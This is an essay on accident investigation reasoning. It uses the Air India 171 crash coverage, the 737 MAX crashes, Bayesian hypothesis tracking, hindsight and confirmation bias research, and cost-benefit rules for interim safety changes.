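### The leak, the switch test and the burnt panel

In February 2026 the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera claimed that Indian investigators were preparing to blame one of the pilots for an "almost certainly" intentional act. Hindustan Times' *AI 171 pilot 'intentionally shut fuel switches'* relayed the story. Corriere called the captain the main suspect and cited unnamed sources in Western aviation agencies, who said that cleaned-up cockpit audio showed which pilot had moved the switches and ruled out a mistake. They also said that American experts had never found, in simulator tests, a failure that shut down both engines. The Indian authorities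 did not respond to either newspaper.

The sources might well have known something. They described AAIB staff travelling to Washington in December to re-examine the recordings at the NTSB's laboratories, and American advisers had been part of the investigation from the start. But nobody has published the audio, and the AAIB has told India's Supreme Court that the law absolutely forbids disclosing it (Saxena, 2026, *‘In Final Stage…’, Centre To SC On Probe*). The simulator tests add less than they seem to, because a simulator reproduces only the failures that someone has programmed into it. The Comet committee's list had the same limit. The simulator tests also could not distinguish a deliberate act from an accidental one, so the claim about intent depends on a recording that outsiders cannot hear.

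Corriere's sources also expected a "political" evaluation of the conclusions, which might lead to a more cautious final report. This makes the leak hard to disprove, since the sources could attribute a different conclusion to politics. Pilots' associations and the captain's family say there is a planned attempt to blame the captain. For now, deliberate action is a hypothesis supported by anonymous sources. An engineer can consider it as a possible cause without repeating it as a fact about the captain.

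The next claim concerned another Air India 787. On 1 February 2026, as its crew started the engines in London, a fuel switch twice failed to stay latched in RUN. Zee News' *Air India plane's fuel control switches found to be okay* reports that, according to the ministry, engineers found both switches satisfactory, but pushing one in the wrong direction with a finger or thumb moved it easily from RUN to CUTOFF. The ministry blamed this on incorrect handling and advised the airline to circulate Boeing's procedure. Whatever happened at Ahmedabad, a switch designer might be more interested in how easily the switch moved than in whether it was handled correctly.

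India's aviation regulator then had a switch tested in Seattle. In late July a minister told Parliament in a written reply that the test had found "no abnormality" and that an inspection of the surrounding thrust control module was still under way. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) and Goel's *No fuel switch defect found in AI-171 crash probe*, published by the Business Standard, both reported this as a test on the aircraft that had crashed. The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* correctly linked the test to the February incident.

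A careful reader could have caught the error in the minister's own words, which Business Today's *Air India AI 171 crash* quotes at length under a headline about the crash. He said the regulator had ordered the test as part of "continued airworthiness", which means keeping in-service aircraft safe. The AAIB, which is investigating the crash, did not order it. Someone who saw both the IANS and Business Standard stories might have counted two confirmations that the crashed aircraft's switches were sound, when there was only one written reply and it concerned a different aircraft. AI incident databases compiled from news stories can contain the same kind of duplicate.

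An article that identifies the aircraft correctly can still be wrong about other details. Hindustan Times' *No abnormality found in fuel control switch of Boeing 787 fleet* got the aircraft right but said investigators had found the crashed jet's switches in the cutoff position. They had found them in RUN, and the flight recorder also showed them in RUN at the end of the flight.

At the end of November, the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the AAIB to examine an electrical fire that occurred on the crashed aircraft on 9 January 2022. NDTV's *अहमदाबाद क्रैश से 3 साल पहले ही जल गया था* published photographs and described the aircraft's technical log. As the jet descended towards Frankfurt, the crew received an alert about one of its main power lines. On the ground, an engineer cleared the fault messages and signed the aircraft back into service. He then opened a power distribution panel and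 found a large switch with burn marks on its contacts and wiring. The airline reportedly replaced the damaged panel that year.

The federation represents pilots and is among those asking the Supreme Court for an independent investigation, so it has an interest in a technical cause. Its evidence for the fire is still fairly good, because an engineer wrote the log entry more than three years before anyone could have had a stake in explaining the crash. But in its letter, as quoted in Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*, the federation expressly avoids claiming that the fire caused or contributed to the crash. The AAIB's preliminary report does not mention the fire, so a reader can't tell whether investigators had looked at it and found nothing, or had not yet looked.

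Official updates have added little. In its interim statement on the first anniversary, the AAIB claimed significant progress but gave no specific findings, according to Rediff's *AI171 crash* (2026). AVweb repeated a Reuters report that work on the engines was delaying the final report. Saxena reports that the Supreme Court expected a draft in a sealed cover in early October, and that on 18 November the government said the investigation was in its final stages. When Eastern Eye reported on the pilots' letter on 1 December 2026, the final report had not appeared and had no publication date.

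### What the press got right about the 737 MAX

Specialists who met in Taipei in November 2019 took a more mixed view than Searle, whose position that only the investigators' word matters is easy to accept after Spring and Ahmedabad. The meeting was held by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that promotes aviation safety. Werfelman (2020) described the discussion in the Foundation's magazine, in *Defining 'Most Suitable and Quickest'*.

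The panel discussed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. Journalists had quickly identified the role of MCAS, an automatic flight-control feature that responded to false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. Werfelman writes that many of the facts they uncovered appeared consistent with the later final report on the first crash and the preliminary report on the second. Boeing and the regulators started to deal with the problems before any final report existed. The panel also asked whether releasing the Indonesian investigators' findings faster might have helped prevent the second crash.

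The panellists agreed that journalism could not replace a methodical forensic investigation, and noted that investigators face a greater burden of proof than reporters. But they wanted officials to publish established facts sooner. Without credible information, the public and the press speculate, which makes it harder to find effective remedies.

The MAX record supports reading the press early, but less strongly than it seems to. Werfelman compared the facts that journalists got right with the official reports, but did not count the claims that turned out to be wrong. The MAX stories were also about how software behaved, and reporters could check those claims with engineers and against documents, and then against a second accident. They have no comparable way to check what a pilot intended. In Spring, the Associated Press accurately reported what Herman had said, but Herman was mistaken.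 So a reader should ask how the person quoted could know, even when the news outlet has a good reputation.

How much evidence an engineer needs also depends on the decision. Checking one's own product for a similar weakness wastes little effort if the report proves false. A permanent redesign can be expensive, and if it targets the wrong cause, it may divert attention from the real one. The grades below are judgements and assume that no independent evidence supports the claim.

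| Source | Enough on its own for | Not enough on its own for |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder data released by investigators | An interim measure, or a provisional lesson about what the machine did | Deciding who or what made it happen |
| Other facts in a preliminary report | An interim measure or a provisional lesson | Ruling out a cause it does not mention |
| Physical remains | Checking one's own design | Reconstructing positions before impact |
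| Company statement | An interim measure, if it warns of a hazard | Withdrawing a precaution, if it reassures |
| Police or rescuers' remarks | Questions for investigators | A design change |
| Witness account | An attempt to reproduce what the witness describes | Fixing the order or timing of events |
| Leak from unnamed sources | Checking one's own design | A permanent redesign, or any claim about a person's conduct |
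| Outside expert's comment | Adding a hypothesis to test | Counting as further evidence |

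## Keeping several explanations open

Once engineers have sorted the claims about an accident, they have to work out which explanations those claims support. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the American geologist Chamberlin urged investigators to develop every reasonable explanation at the same time. He warned against the temptation to pick the most likely one and see how well each new fact fits it.

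### Chamberlin's method

Chamberlin thought that a hasty explanation becomes a *ruling theory* in stages. Someone offers it, applies it tentatively to new facts and then adopts it, until it controls what people look for and how they interpret what they find. People grow fond of explanations they thought of themselves, as parents do of their children, and without meaning to, they start noticing the facts that fit and neglecting the rest. He did not think it helped much to hold a theory "provisionally", because a person can take months to reach a conclusion and still have looked at only one side of the evidence. AECL's search for the Therac-25's fault narrowed to a single switch in much this way.

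A *working hypothesis* is better than a ruling theory because the investigator uses it to decide which facts to collect rather than to defend a view. But Chamberlin saw that a single working hypothesis easily turns into a ruling theory. An investigator with several hypotheses has less reason to favour any one. Each hypothesis also suggests its own tests, so the investigator collects facts that would have looked trivial under the others.

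The method also makes it easier to see that several causes acted together. Geologists of Chamberlin's day argued over whether rivers, glaciers or a sagging of the earth's crust had made the basins of the Great Lakes. He thought there was good evidence for each, and that the question was how much each process had contributed. Accidents often have several causes too, so more than one explanation on a list may be true.

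Chamberlin argued from experience and ran no experiments, but modern investigators have given similar advice. ESReDA's *Guidelines for Safety Investigations of Accidents* (2009), written by a European association of industrial and academic safety specialists, recommends that a team with members from different disciplines generate the hypotheses. If the team can't agree, it may leave more than one scenario open, and a similar accident may later settle which is right.

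### What to write down

Chamberlin admitted that his method was hard to put into words, since people can express only one line of thought at a time. A written record with one entry per hypothesis avoids most of that difficulty.

The invented regional jet that ran off a wet runway already has two hypotheses for its missing brake pressure, standing water and a faulty wheel-speed sensor. A third possibility is that a hydraulic valve stuck shut. Forty days after the accident, an engineer at the second manufacturer might write this entry for the sensor:

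| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The wheels were spinning, but a wheel-speed sensor failed to register it, so the protective feature held the brakes off |
| Evidence for | Brake pressure at zero for six seconds (fits the other two explanations equally well) |
| Evidence against | No sensor faults in this aircraft's maintenance log for two years |
| What would refute it | A bench test showing that the sensors from the wreck work |
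| Confidence | 0.30 on day 40 |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for wheel-speed sensing |
| Review date | Day 70, or when investigators next publish something |
| Design changes that depend on it | Replacing the sensors with a different type |

Each claim needs to be specific enough that evidence could disprove it. If the Comet committee had listed fatigue in the wing and fatigue in the cabin separately, it could have seen that it had considered one much less carefully than the other.

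The refutation field records an observation that would count against the hypothesis. It is the hardest field to fill in honestly, and is best filled in before the evidence arrives. If nobody can name such an observation, no later report can change anyone's mind about the hypothesis. For the electrical theory of the Air India 171 crash, the entry could be that the emergency turbine deployed only after the fuel switches moved.

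The owner looks for evidence on both sides and keeps the entry up to date. Ideally, the owner is not the person who first proposed the explanation. The last field links the explanation to the design changes it supports. Replacing the sensors makes sense only if the sensors were at fault, while the manufacturer's two-second limit would help with either a sensor fault or standing water. When confidence in an explanation falls, the team can see which changes are no longer justified.

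### Updating the numbers

The confidence figures can be rough, but they should change consistently, following Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis's new probability is its old probability times the probability of seeing the new evidence if that hypothesis were true, divided by the sum of these products across all the hypotheses so that the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the engineer gives standing water a probability of 0.5, the sensor 0.3 and the valve 0.2. A newspaper then reports, citing an unnamed source, that investigators have asked the airport for its drainage records. The engineer puts the chance of such a report appearing at 0.6 if water was the cause, 0.3 if a sensor failed and 0.1 if a valve stuck. If a sensor had failed, investigators would still want to know whether the wheels could have spun, but they would have less reason to ask if a valve had stuck. These last three figures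 have to allow for the source being mistaken, because the engineer has seen a newspaper report and not the request itself.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of the report if true | Product | After | After wrongly counting it twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing water | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Faulty sensor | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Stuck valve | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

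The products add up to 0.41, so the probability that water was the cause is 0.30 divided by 0.41, or about 0.73. Water is now clearly the most likely explanation, but there is still more than one chance in four that it is wrong.

The last column shows the probabilities after a second newspaper repeats the story and the engineer multiplies by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again. The valve's probability drops from about one in twenty to about one in a hundred, although nobody has learned anything new about the valve. If the engineer counted ten newspapers carrying the same leak, the probability of standing water would exceed 99.9%.

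The mistake is in the second set of likelihoods. Once the first report is out, the engineer should ask how probable the second report is, given both the explanation and the first report. A newspaper that copies its rivals would have run the story whatever caused the accident, so its report is equally probable under all three explanations and doesn't change their probabilities. If the second newspaper found its own source, its report deserves some weight, though less than the first report if both sources heard the same rumour.

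The calculation also assumes that exactly one explanation on the list is true. If the engineer thinks water and a weak sensor might have acted together, that combination needs its own entry.

### When the true cause is missing from the list

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the explanations someone has written down. If the true cause is missing, the probabilities will still add up to one, and a wrong explanation will rank as the most probable.

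Suppose the next release of recorder data shows that the jet's nose-wheel steering also went dead for those six seconds. This would be unlikely under any of the three explanations, and the engineer puts its probability at 0.02 if water was the cause and 0.01 for each of the other two. Starting from the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rule gives water 0.67, the sensor 0.20 and the valve 0.13. Water gains a little on the other two, but the products add up to only 0.015, which means the engineer's whole list gave the observation a 1.5% chance. A total that low is a good reason to look for another explanation, such as an electrical fault affecting both systems.

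One safeguard is to reserve some probability for "something else" from the start. If the engineer reserves 0.2, the three named explanations fall to 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. It is hard to estimate how probable any piece of evidence would be under a cause nobody has thought of. If the engineer guesses 0.3 for the dead steering, "something else" rises from 0.2 to about 0.83, which rightly warns the engineer that the cause may not be among the three named.

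For the leak about drainage records, the probability of "something else" depends heavily on the guessed likelihood. A likelihood of 0.1 would leave "something else" at about 0.06, while 0.6 would put it at about 0.27. Recording that range is more honest than choosing one figure. The size of the reserve is also a judgement. If a team has kept its old lists, it can check how often the eventual cause was missing from them at the same stage. Otherwise it will have to guess, and should probably guess higher for a new kind of machine.

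ESReDA similarly lets investigators collect more facts, add hypotheses or call the investigation inconclusive when the evidence doesn't fit their hypotheses. An engineer keeping a private list of explanations should have the same options.

### Hindsight

This relies on people remembering what they thought before the latest evidence came in, and they may be bad at it. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Each description came with four possible outcomes. Some students did not learn how the event had ended. The others read that one of the outcomes had happened, and for most of them this was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

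About 370 students took part in this first experiment. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%.

The ending students believed also changed which facts they considered important. The description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after severe setbacks. One set of students rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkas had.

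In a second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and were asked to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who had not been told. A third group of 94 had to guess how uninformed students had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. So these students could not set the knowledge aside even when they tried.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, though pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online collection of replications, lists both studies and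 another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. But Pinto and Seda and colleagues both studied depressive symptoms and described their results in nearly the same words, so they may well have used the same sample. If they did, counting two failures would repeat the mistake with the leaked story. The effect is probably real, but its size with these materials is uncertain, and reading short stories about distant events is quite different from investigating an accident.

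In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. He thinks it might help to have them reconstruct how things looked before. A dated record reduces the need for reconstruction, because engineers can read the confidence figure written on day 40. In the 1975 paper, he also describes a study of people who had predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they later recalled their predictions, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. An engineer who updates the record should therefore add a new line and leave the old figure in place.

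### Investigators who already have a suspect

*Confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes and overlook the rest, affects the search for new evidence, whereas hindsight distorts views of the past. Investigators often call confirmation bias tunnel vision. MacLean tested it using workplace accidents in her doctoral dissertation, *Investigating Industrial Investigators* (2010). She and her supervisors, Brimacombe and Lindsay, later published *Investigating Industrial Investigation* (2013) on the same subject.

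MacLean first surveyed professional investigators. Of the 169 who answered one question, 86% thought the best person to investigate an incident was someone who knew, or had some idea of, the people, equipment or job involved. She then tested the effect of such knowledge by having 153 undergraduates investigate a fictional incident in which a truck tyre exploded while a worker was inflating it, injuring a bystander. Beforehand, some of the students had read that the worker had a poor safety record, and others had read that the tyre had one.

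All the students read the same account of the incident and divided 100% of the cause among the worker, the tyre and anything else. Those who had read about an unsafe worker gave him 61% and the tyre 27%. Those who had read about an unsafe tyre gave it 55% and the worker 36%. Every student then received two more pieces of evidence, one pointing mostly to the worker and the other mostly to the tyre. Their average confidence in their answers still rose, from 67 to 79 out of 100.

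Half the students had also watched a short slideshow about tunnel vision, which advised them to consider alternatives. It made no difference to their first answers. By the end, students who had started with the unsafe worker and seen the slideshow no longer blamed him significantly more than the tyre, while those who had not seen it still did. But among students who had started with the unsafe tyre, those who had seen the slideshow ended up blaming the worker more. The slideshow seems to have shifted students towards blaming people, which MacLean's students tended to do anyway, more than it reduced tunnel vision. In a sample of 48 answers, students who had seen it listed an average of 1.9 possible causes, barely more than the others' 1.8.

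MacLean repeated the experiment with professional investigators. She reports that the safety histories biased them too, and that the education reduced the bias. This is more encouraging than the student results, and more relevant to engineers. Neither she nor Fischhoff tested a written hypothesis record, so the case for keeping one is indirect. Still, requiring people to write down alternatives seems safer than only advising them to think of some.

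The professionals who valued inside knowledge had good reason to, since someone who knows a machine will think of failures that an outsider would miss. A team can keep that advantage by writing its first list of hypotheses before anyone looks up the safety history of the people and parts involved. It can then add whatever the insiders suggest and record the source of each entry.

### The accident model behind the list

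A team's method can also bias its conclusions. Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) point out in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies* that an industry responds to the causes an analyst names, whether or not they were the actual causes. The causes an analyst names depend partly on the analyst's *accident model*, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter.

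Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight investigation manuals. Every manual contained a model of how accidents happen, whether stated or implied. All eight treated accidents as fairly complicated chains of cause and effect, and generally directed investigators to look at people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers argue that investigators find the kinds of cause their manual has them look for, and that those causes then become the problems that get fixed.

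The researchers compared manuals rather than giving teams with different manuals the same accident to investigate, so their study shows how a model could steer an investigation but not how strongly it does. The claim is still plausible, and ESReDA describes a similar weakness, in which analysts stop at a technical failure or an individual's action and never examine the organisation. It notes that the investigations of the Columbia space shuttle accident and the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion brought in social scientists to look for organisational causes.

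All three explanations for the invented jet's overrun come from one model, in which a physical fault or condition leads to the accident. An analyst who thinks of safety as a matter of control would ask why the protective feature had no time limit and who approved that design. An analyst of organisations might ask why nobody cleared the drain beside the runway. If every explanation on the list involves the same kind of cause, such as parts or the crew, the team should add at least one of another kind before it assigns probabilities.

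### Getting more out of one accident

Serious accidents are rare, so an engineer may have only one case to learn from. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied how organisations cope with this problem. Organisations can study the one event in more detail, or they can also consider events that nearly happened or that they only imagine. March and his colleagues warn that these methods don't guarantee valid knowledge.

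Near misses are the stronger of the two because they happened. Suppose the airline has recorder data from 900 other landings by the same type of jet, 300 on wet runways and 600 on dry ones. Brake pressure came late on nine landings, all on wet runways. If failing sensors caused the delays, and failed equally often in any weather, the chance that all nine would be on wet runways is one third to the ninth power, or about one in 20,000. That is strong evidence against the sensor hypothesis as the engineer wrote it, but much weaker evidence against a sensor that fails when it gets wet. That hypothesis was not on the list and now belongs there.

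In the nine landings, late braking on this aircraft type was associated with wet runways, but this does not establish what happened on the night of the accident. Crews also report only some near misses to engineers and forget others. Automatically recorded data avoid that problem and include landings that nobody on board found unusual.

An engineer can also imagine variants of the accident, changing one condition and working out what would have happened under each hypothesis. On a dry runway, the brakes would have worked at once if water was the cause, but would still have failed if a valve had stuck. On a runway 350 metres longer, the jet might have stopped safely, and nobody would have investigated, even though its recorder held the same six seconds of zero pressure. That possibility is a reason to search the records of uneventful landings for the same pattern.

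The two variants help the engineer decide which records to request or which test to run. Neither is an observation, so neither should change the probabilities. The person who imagines an event also chooses its consequences, so counting it as evidence would mean counting that person's own assumptions as evidence.

### Does a long list delay action?

Engineers with a fleet in service may object that they have no time to consider several hypotheses. Chamberlin partly agreed. He warned that people who follow every shift in the evidence can become indecisive, and that sticking to a poorer policy may work better than wavering between good ones. In practical matters, he wrote, "Despatch may be more important than accuracy." MacLean's results suggest that this drawback is real, since students who had learned about tunnel vision were less confident in their conclusions and wanted more information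 before reaching them.

A team can act before it knows which explanation is right. The Comet committee had half a dozen possible causes, yet the aircraft returned to service about ten weeks after the Elba crash, which turned out to be too soon.

Vacillation is easier to prevent than ignorance, because a team can set review dates and ignore small changes in the evidence between them, unless something arrives that would refute an entry or reveal an urgent danger. The team can also stop working on an improbable explanation but keep it on the list, with a note of what evidence would make them reconsider it. For the invented jet, the engineers could write three entries and a line for "something else" in an afternoon. They could warn crews about late braking that same day, because how probable an explanation must be to justify a precaution depends on the effort the precaution takes and the harm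 it might prevent, and a warning takes very little effort.

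## Deciding what to change before the cause is known

A team with a list of possible causes has to decide whether to change anything now and, if so, what. The two decisions are easier to make separately. Otherwise an engineer who dislikes one proposed redesign may argue that the evidence is too weak for any action, while a frightened company may accept whatever redesign is ready.

### A rule for acting early

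To decide whether to act, a team can compare the harm that a change would probably prevent during the wait with what the change would cost. It should act now if

p × e × n × L > C + h

The table defines each term and gives a value for the invented regional jet. Its manufacturer expects the final report in 18 months and is considering warning crews to expect late braking on wet runways and allow extra distance. The hypothesis is that standing water was the cause, with a probability of 0.40 after the reserve for unlisted causes.

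| Term | Meaning | Value for the crew warning |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the hypothesis is right | 0.40 |
| e | Share of the risk that the change removes if the hypothesis is right | 0.5 |
| n | Accidents expected during the wait if the hypothesis is right and nobody changes anything | 0.1 |
| L | Loss per accident, with deaths and injuries given a money value | $150 million |
| C | Cost of the change | $1 million, mostly from lighter loads on short runways |
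| h | Expected harm that the change itself adds | $0.5 million, from crews who brake too hard and burst tyres |

The left side comes to $3 million and the right side to $1.5 million, so the manufacturer should send the warning.

Engineers may disagree about p, so it can help to work out how high it needs to be. Here the break-even value is 1.5 / (0.5 × 0.1 × 150) = 0.2, so the warning is worth sending if the water explanation has a better than one in five chance of being right. The manufacturer can therefore act on a hypothesis it thinks is probably false, without anyone pretending that investigators have established the cause.

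None of these inputs is precise. Halving any one of p, e, n or L would make the warning only break even, so the case for it is fair but not overwhelming. If a plausible change in one number would reverse the decision, the team should spend its time estimating that number better. People who object to putting a price on deaths can count expected deaths instead, but they will still have to decide how much cost and disruption to accept to prevent one.

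### Reversible changes and evidence that is due soon

The rule compares acting now with doing nothing until the final report. A team can often instead wait a few weeks for one particular piece of evidence, which is sometimes better even when the rule favours acting now.

Suppose the manufacturer could replace every wheel-speed sensor in the fleet for $2 million. The sensor explanation has a probability of 0.24, and new sensors would remove 90% of the risk if it is right. With the same n and L, the expected benefit is $3.24 million, which exceeds the cost, so the replacement passes. But a bench test next month will show whether the sensors from the wreck work.

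Waiting for the test gives the manufacturer a 76% chance of saving the $2 million, which is worth $1.52 million on average. The extra month of risk costs it one eighteenth of the expected benefit, or $0.18 million, so it should wait. If accidents were ten times as likely, the month would cost $1.8 million and the manufacturer should replace the sensors at once.

The warning to crews is different because the manufacturer can withdraw it. The warning costs about $83,000 a month and has an expected benefit of $167,000 a month. If the next piece of evidence goes against the water explanation, the manufacturer loses only what it has spent so far, whereas it can't recover the money spent on sensors. Changes that are easy to undo therefore need less evidence than permanent ones.

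Deciding to withdraw a precaution also requires its own evidence. AECL lacked that evidence when it let hospitals stop visually checking the Therac-25's turntable.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. A false sensor reading had led MCAS, an automatic flight-control feature, to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, which airlines must follow.

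The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the MAX describes the directive, which warned that one false reading could lead to repeated nose-down commands. It told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, a failure in which part of the tail moves when it should not. The directive did not mention MCAS. FAA staff had included the name in a draft, but the agency took it out.

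Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, later explained this choice to the committee. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS, and the FAA thought an unfamiliar name might confuse a crew in an emergency. It wanted pilots to recognise the runaway stabilizer and respond without stopping to diagnose MCAS. This was an argument about h, the harm that a change might add.

Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told the committee that the signs of an MCAS failure were very different from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, and that the directive's long list of symptoms did not help pilots tell the two apart. The directive also required no training. In the rule's terms, she thought e was low. The FAA's worry about confusion had little effect, since Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later, after many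 had asked for information.

On 3 December the FAA estimated the remaining risk using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the result as 15.4 further crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. According to the House Transportation Committee, the estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a life of 30 years. It also assumed that the directive was in force and that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly.

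The FAA issued the directive almost four weeks before this estimate, although The Columbian presents the estimate as the reason for the directive. The FAA told FlightGlobal that it had used other TARAM results to support that decision. Dickson said the December analysis was meant to help the agency decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS.

The committee summarised the estimate as one fatal crash every two years. That is a fair average over 30 years, but the fleet was then less than a tenth of its expected size. For a decision about grounding the MAX, n should be the number of crashes expected before the fix, which the FAA thought would be ready by July 2019.

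If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years and have 15.4 crashes between them, there is one crash for about every 9,400 years of service by a single aircraft. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months add up to 233 such years, so the FAA's assumptions imply roughly 0.025 crashes before July, or a 1 in 40 chance of a crash.

The next table shows how this depends on the crews. It assumes that crashes rise in proportion to the share of crews who fail and that a crash costs $2 billion, based on about 190 deaths at $10 million each plus the loss of the aircraft.

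| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Expected crashes before July 2019 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.025 | $50 million |
| 1 in 20 | 0.125 | $250 million |
| 1 in 5 | 0.5 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 2 | 1.25 | $2.5 billion |

Suppose grounding the fleet for those seven months would have cost $1 billion, an invented figure. Grounding would have removed all the risk, and the FAA had little doubt about MCAS's role, so p and e were both close to one. Grounding would then have been worthwhile if more than one crew in five was likely to fail. If it had cost $3 billion, the threshold would have been three crews in five.

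The FAA's assumption that one crew in 100 would fail was therefore the one to check. The day before the accident, another Lion Air crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, so one of the two crews known to have faced it had failed. Neither crew had seen the directive, and two cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, but they did not support the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would succeed once the directive was issued.

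In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. Even without that test, the FAA had reasons to be cautious. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that, for a different TARAM, he had asked several of the agency's pilots how often crews would fail. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on one in 100.

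Under this rule, someone who assumed in December 2018 that the directive had cut the failure rate from one in two to one in 20 could reasonably have kept the MAX flying. Leaving that assumption untested is harder to defend. The FAA could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator with the false sensor reading and all the alarms it set off, and counted how many recovered. Even an expected loss of $50 million would have justified that test, a clear explanation of MCAS and some practice for pilots.

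Boeing proposed in January 2019 that pilots learn about the revised MCAS by reading about it, and maintained that MCAS did not affect flight safety. On 1 March the FAA agreed, with reservations, to evaluate the proposal. A simulator session was due on 13 March, but Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March, killing 157 people.

The FAA and Boeing have defended the decision to keep the aircraft in service. Dickson said that "immediate aggressive action was being taken", according to Aerospace America. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that pilots were part of the system and that the agency relied on them to do certain things. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own TARAM agreed with the FAA's, and that the FAA's review board had judged that the directive and Boeing's guidance were sufficient until new software was ready.

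At the hearing, Dickson also said that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. He later confirmed in writing that the FAA had known a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and had already decided on a design change when it issued the directive. The two answers are compatible if "root cause" means the full explanation, including how a badly calibrated sensor got onto the aircraft. But MCAS was dangerous whatever had made the sensor wrong, so the FAA could judge the risk without the rest of the explanation.

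Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Transportation Committee, accused the FAA of having "rolled the dice" with passengers' lives. In the hearing record, *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), he questions the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would succeed, but also calls the FAA's analysis tragically correct. The second crash is better evidence that the FAA underestimated the risk, because its assumptions implied only about one chance in 100 of a crash between 3 December and 10 March.

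In written answers, the FAA conceded that the industry's assumptions about response times had not allowed for the full range of pilot experience worldwide. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), which Congress ordered, describes a related weakness. Analysts sometimes vary one input at a time, but the FAA does not fully account for the combined effect of several uncertainties when it compares a result with its risk thresholds. A range of results for the MAX would have shown managers how much the estimated risk depended on pilots' responses.

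The date of the fix was also uncertain. On 27 November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the fix might take about six weeks. The FAA was soon planning for July 2019, roughly five times as long a wait. Meanwhile Boeing kept delivering aircraft, and the fleet grew by nearly 150 between the two crashes. The longer wait and the larger fleet both increased n, so a decision that looked acceptable for six weeks needed to be reconsidered.

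After the second crash, the FAA took three days to ground the MAX. The agency's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) describes "fact-based, data-driven decision making" as the principle that guided its response. On 11 March the FAA said it had no data to draw conclusions from, and by the next day China, Britain, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft.

Under the rule, missing data make p uncertain, but not zero. If grounding the fleet for seven months costs $1 billion, an invented figure, it costs about $5 million a day. If both crashes had the same cause and another was likely within 132 days, the gap between the first two, the expected loss from continuing to fly was about $15 million a day. A temporary grounding was therefore worthwhile if the chance of a shared cause was more than about one in three. Two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within minutes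 of take-off less than five months apart, so one in three seems a modest estimate. The FAA could also have lifted the order within days if the evidence had pointed to different causes.

### Choosing a change that works under several explanations

Once a team has decided to act, it can list the possible changes and estimate how much each would help under each explanation. For the invented jet, the table gives the share of the risk that each of four changes would remove. To find a change's expected benefit, the team multiplies each explanation's probability by the share removed under that explanation, adds the results, and multiplies the total by n × L, which is assumed to be $15 million throughout.

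| Change | Standing water (0.40) | Faulty sensor (0.24) | Stuck valve (0.16) | Something else (0.20) | Expected benefit | C + h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn crews and allow more distance | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | $6.3 million | $1.5 million |
| Let no signal hold the brakes off for more than two seconds | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | $5.3 million | $3 million |
| Replace the wheel-speed sensors | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | $3.2 million | $2 million |
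| Redesign the hydraulic valve | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | $2.2 million | $4 million |

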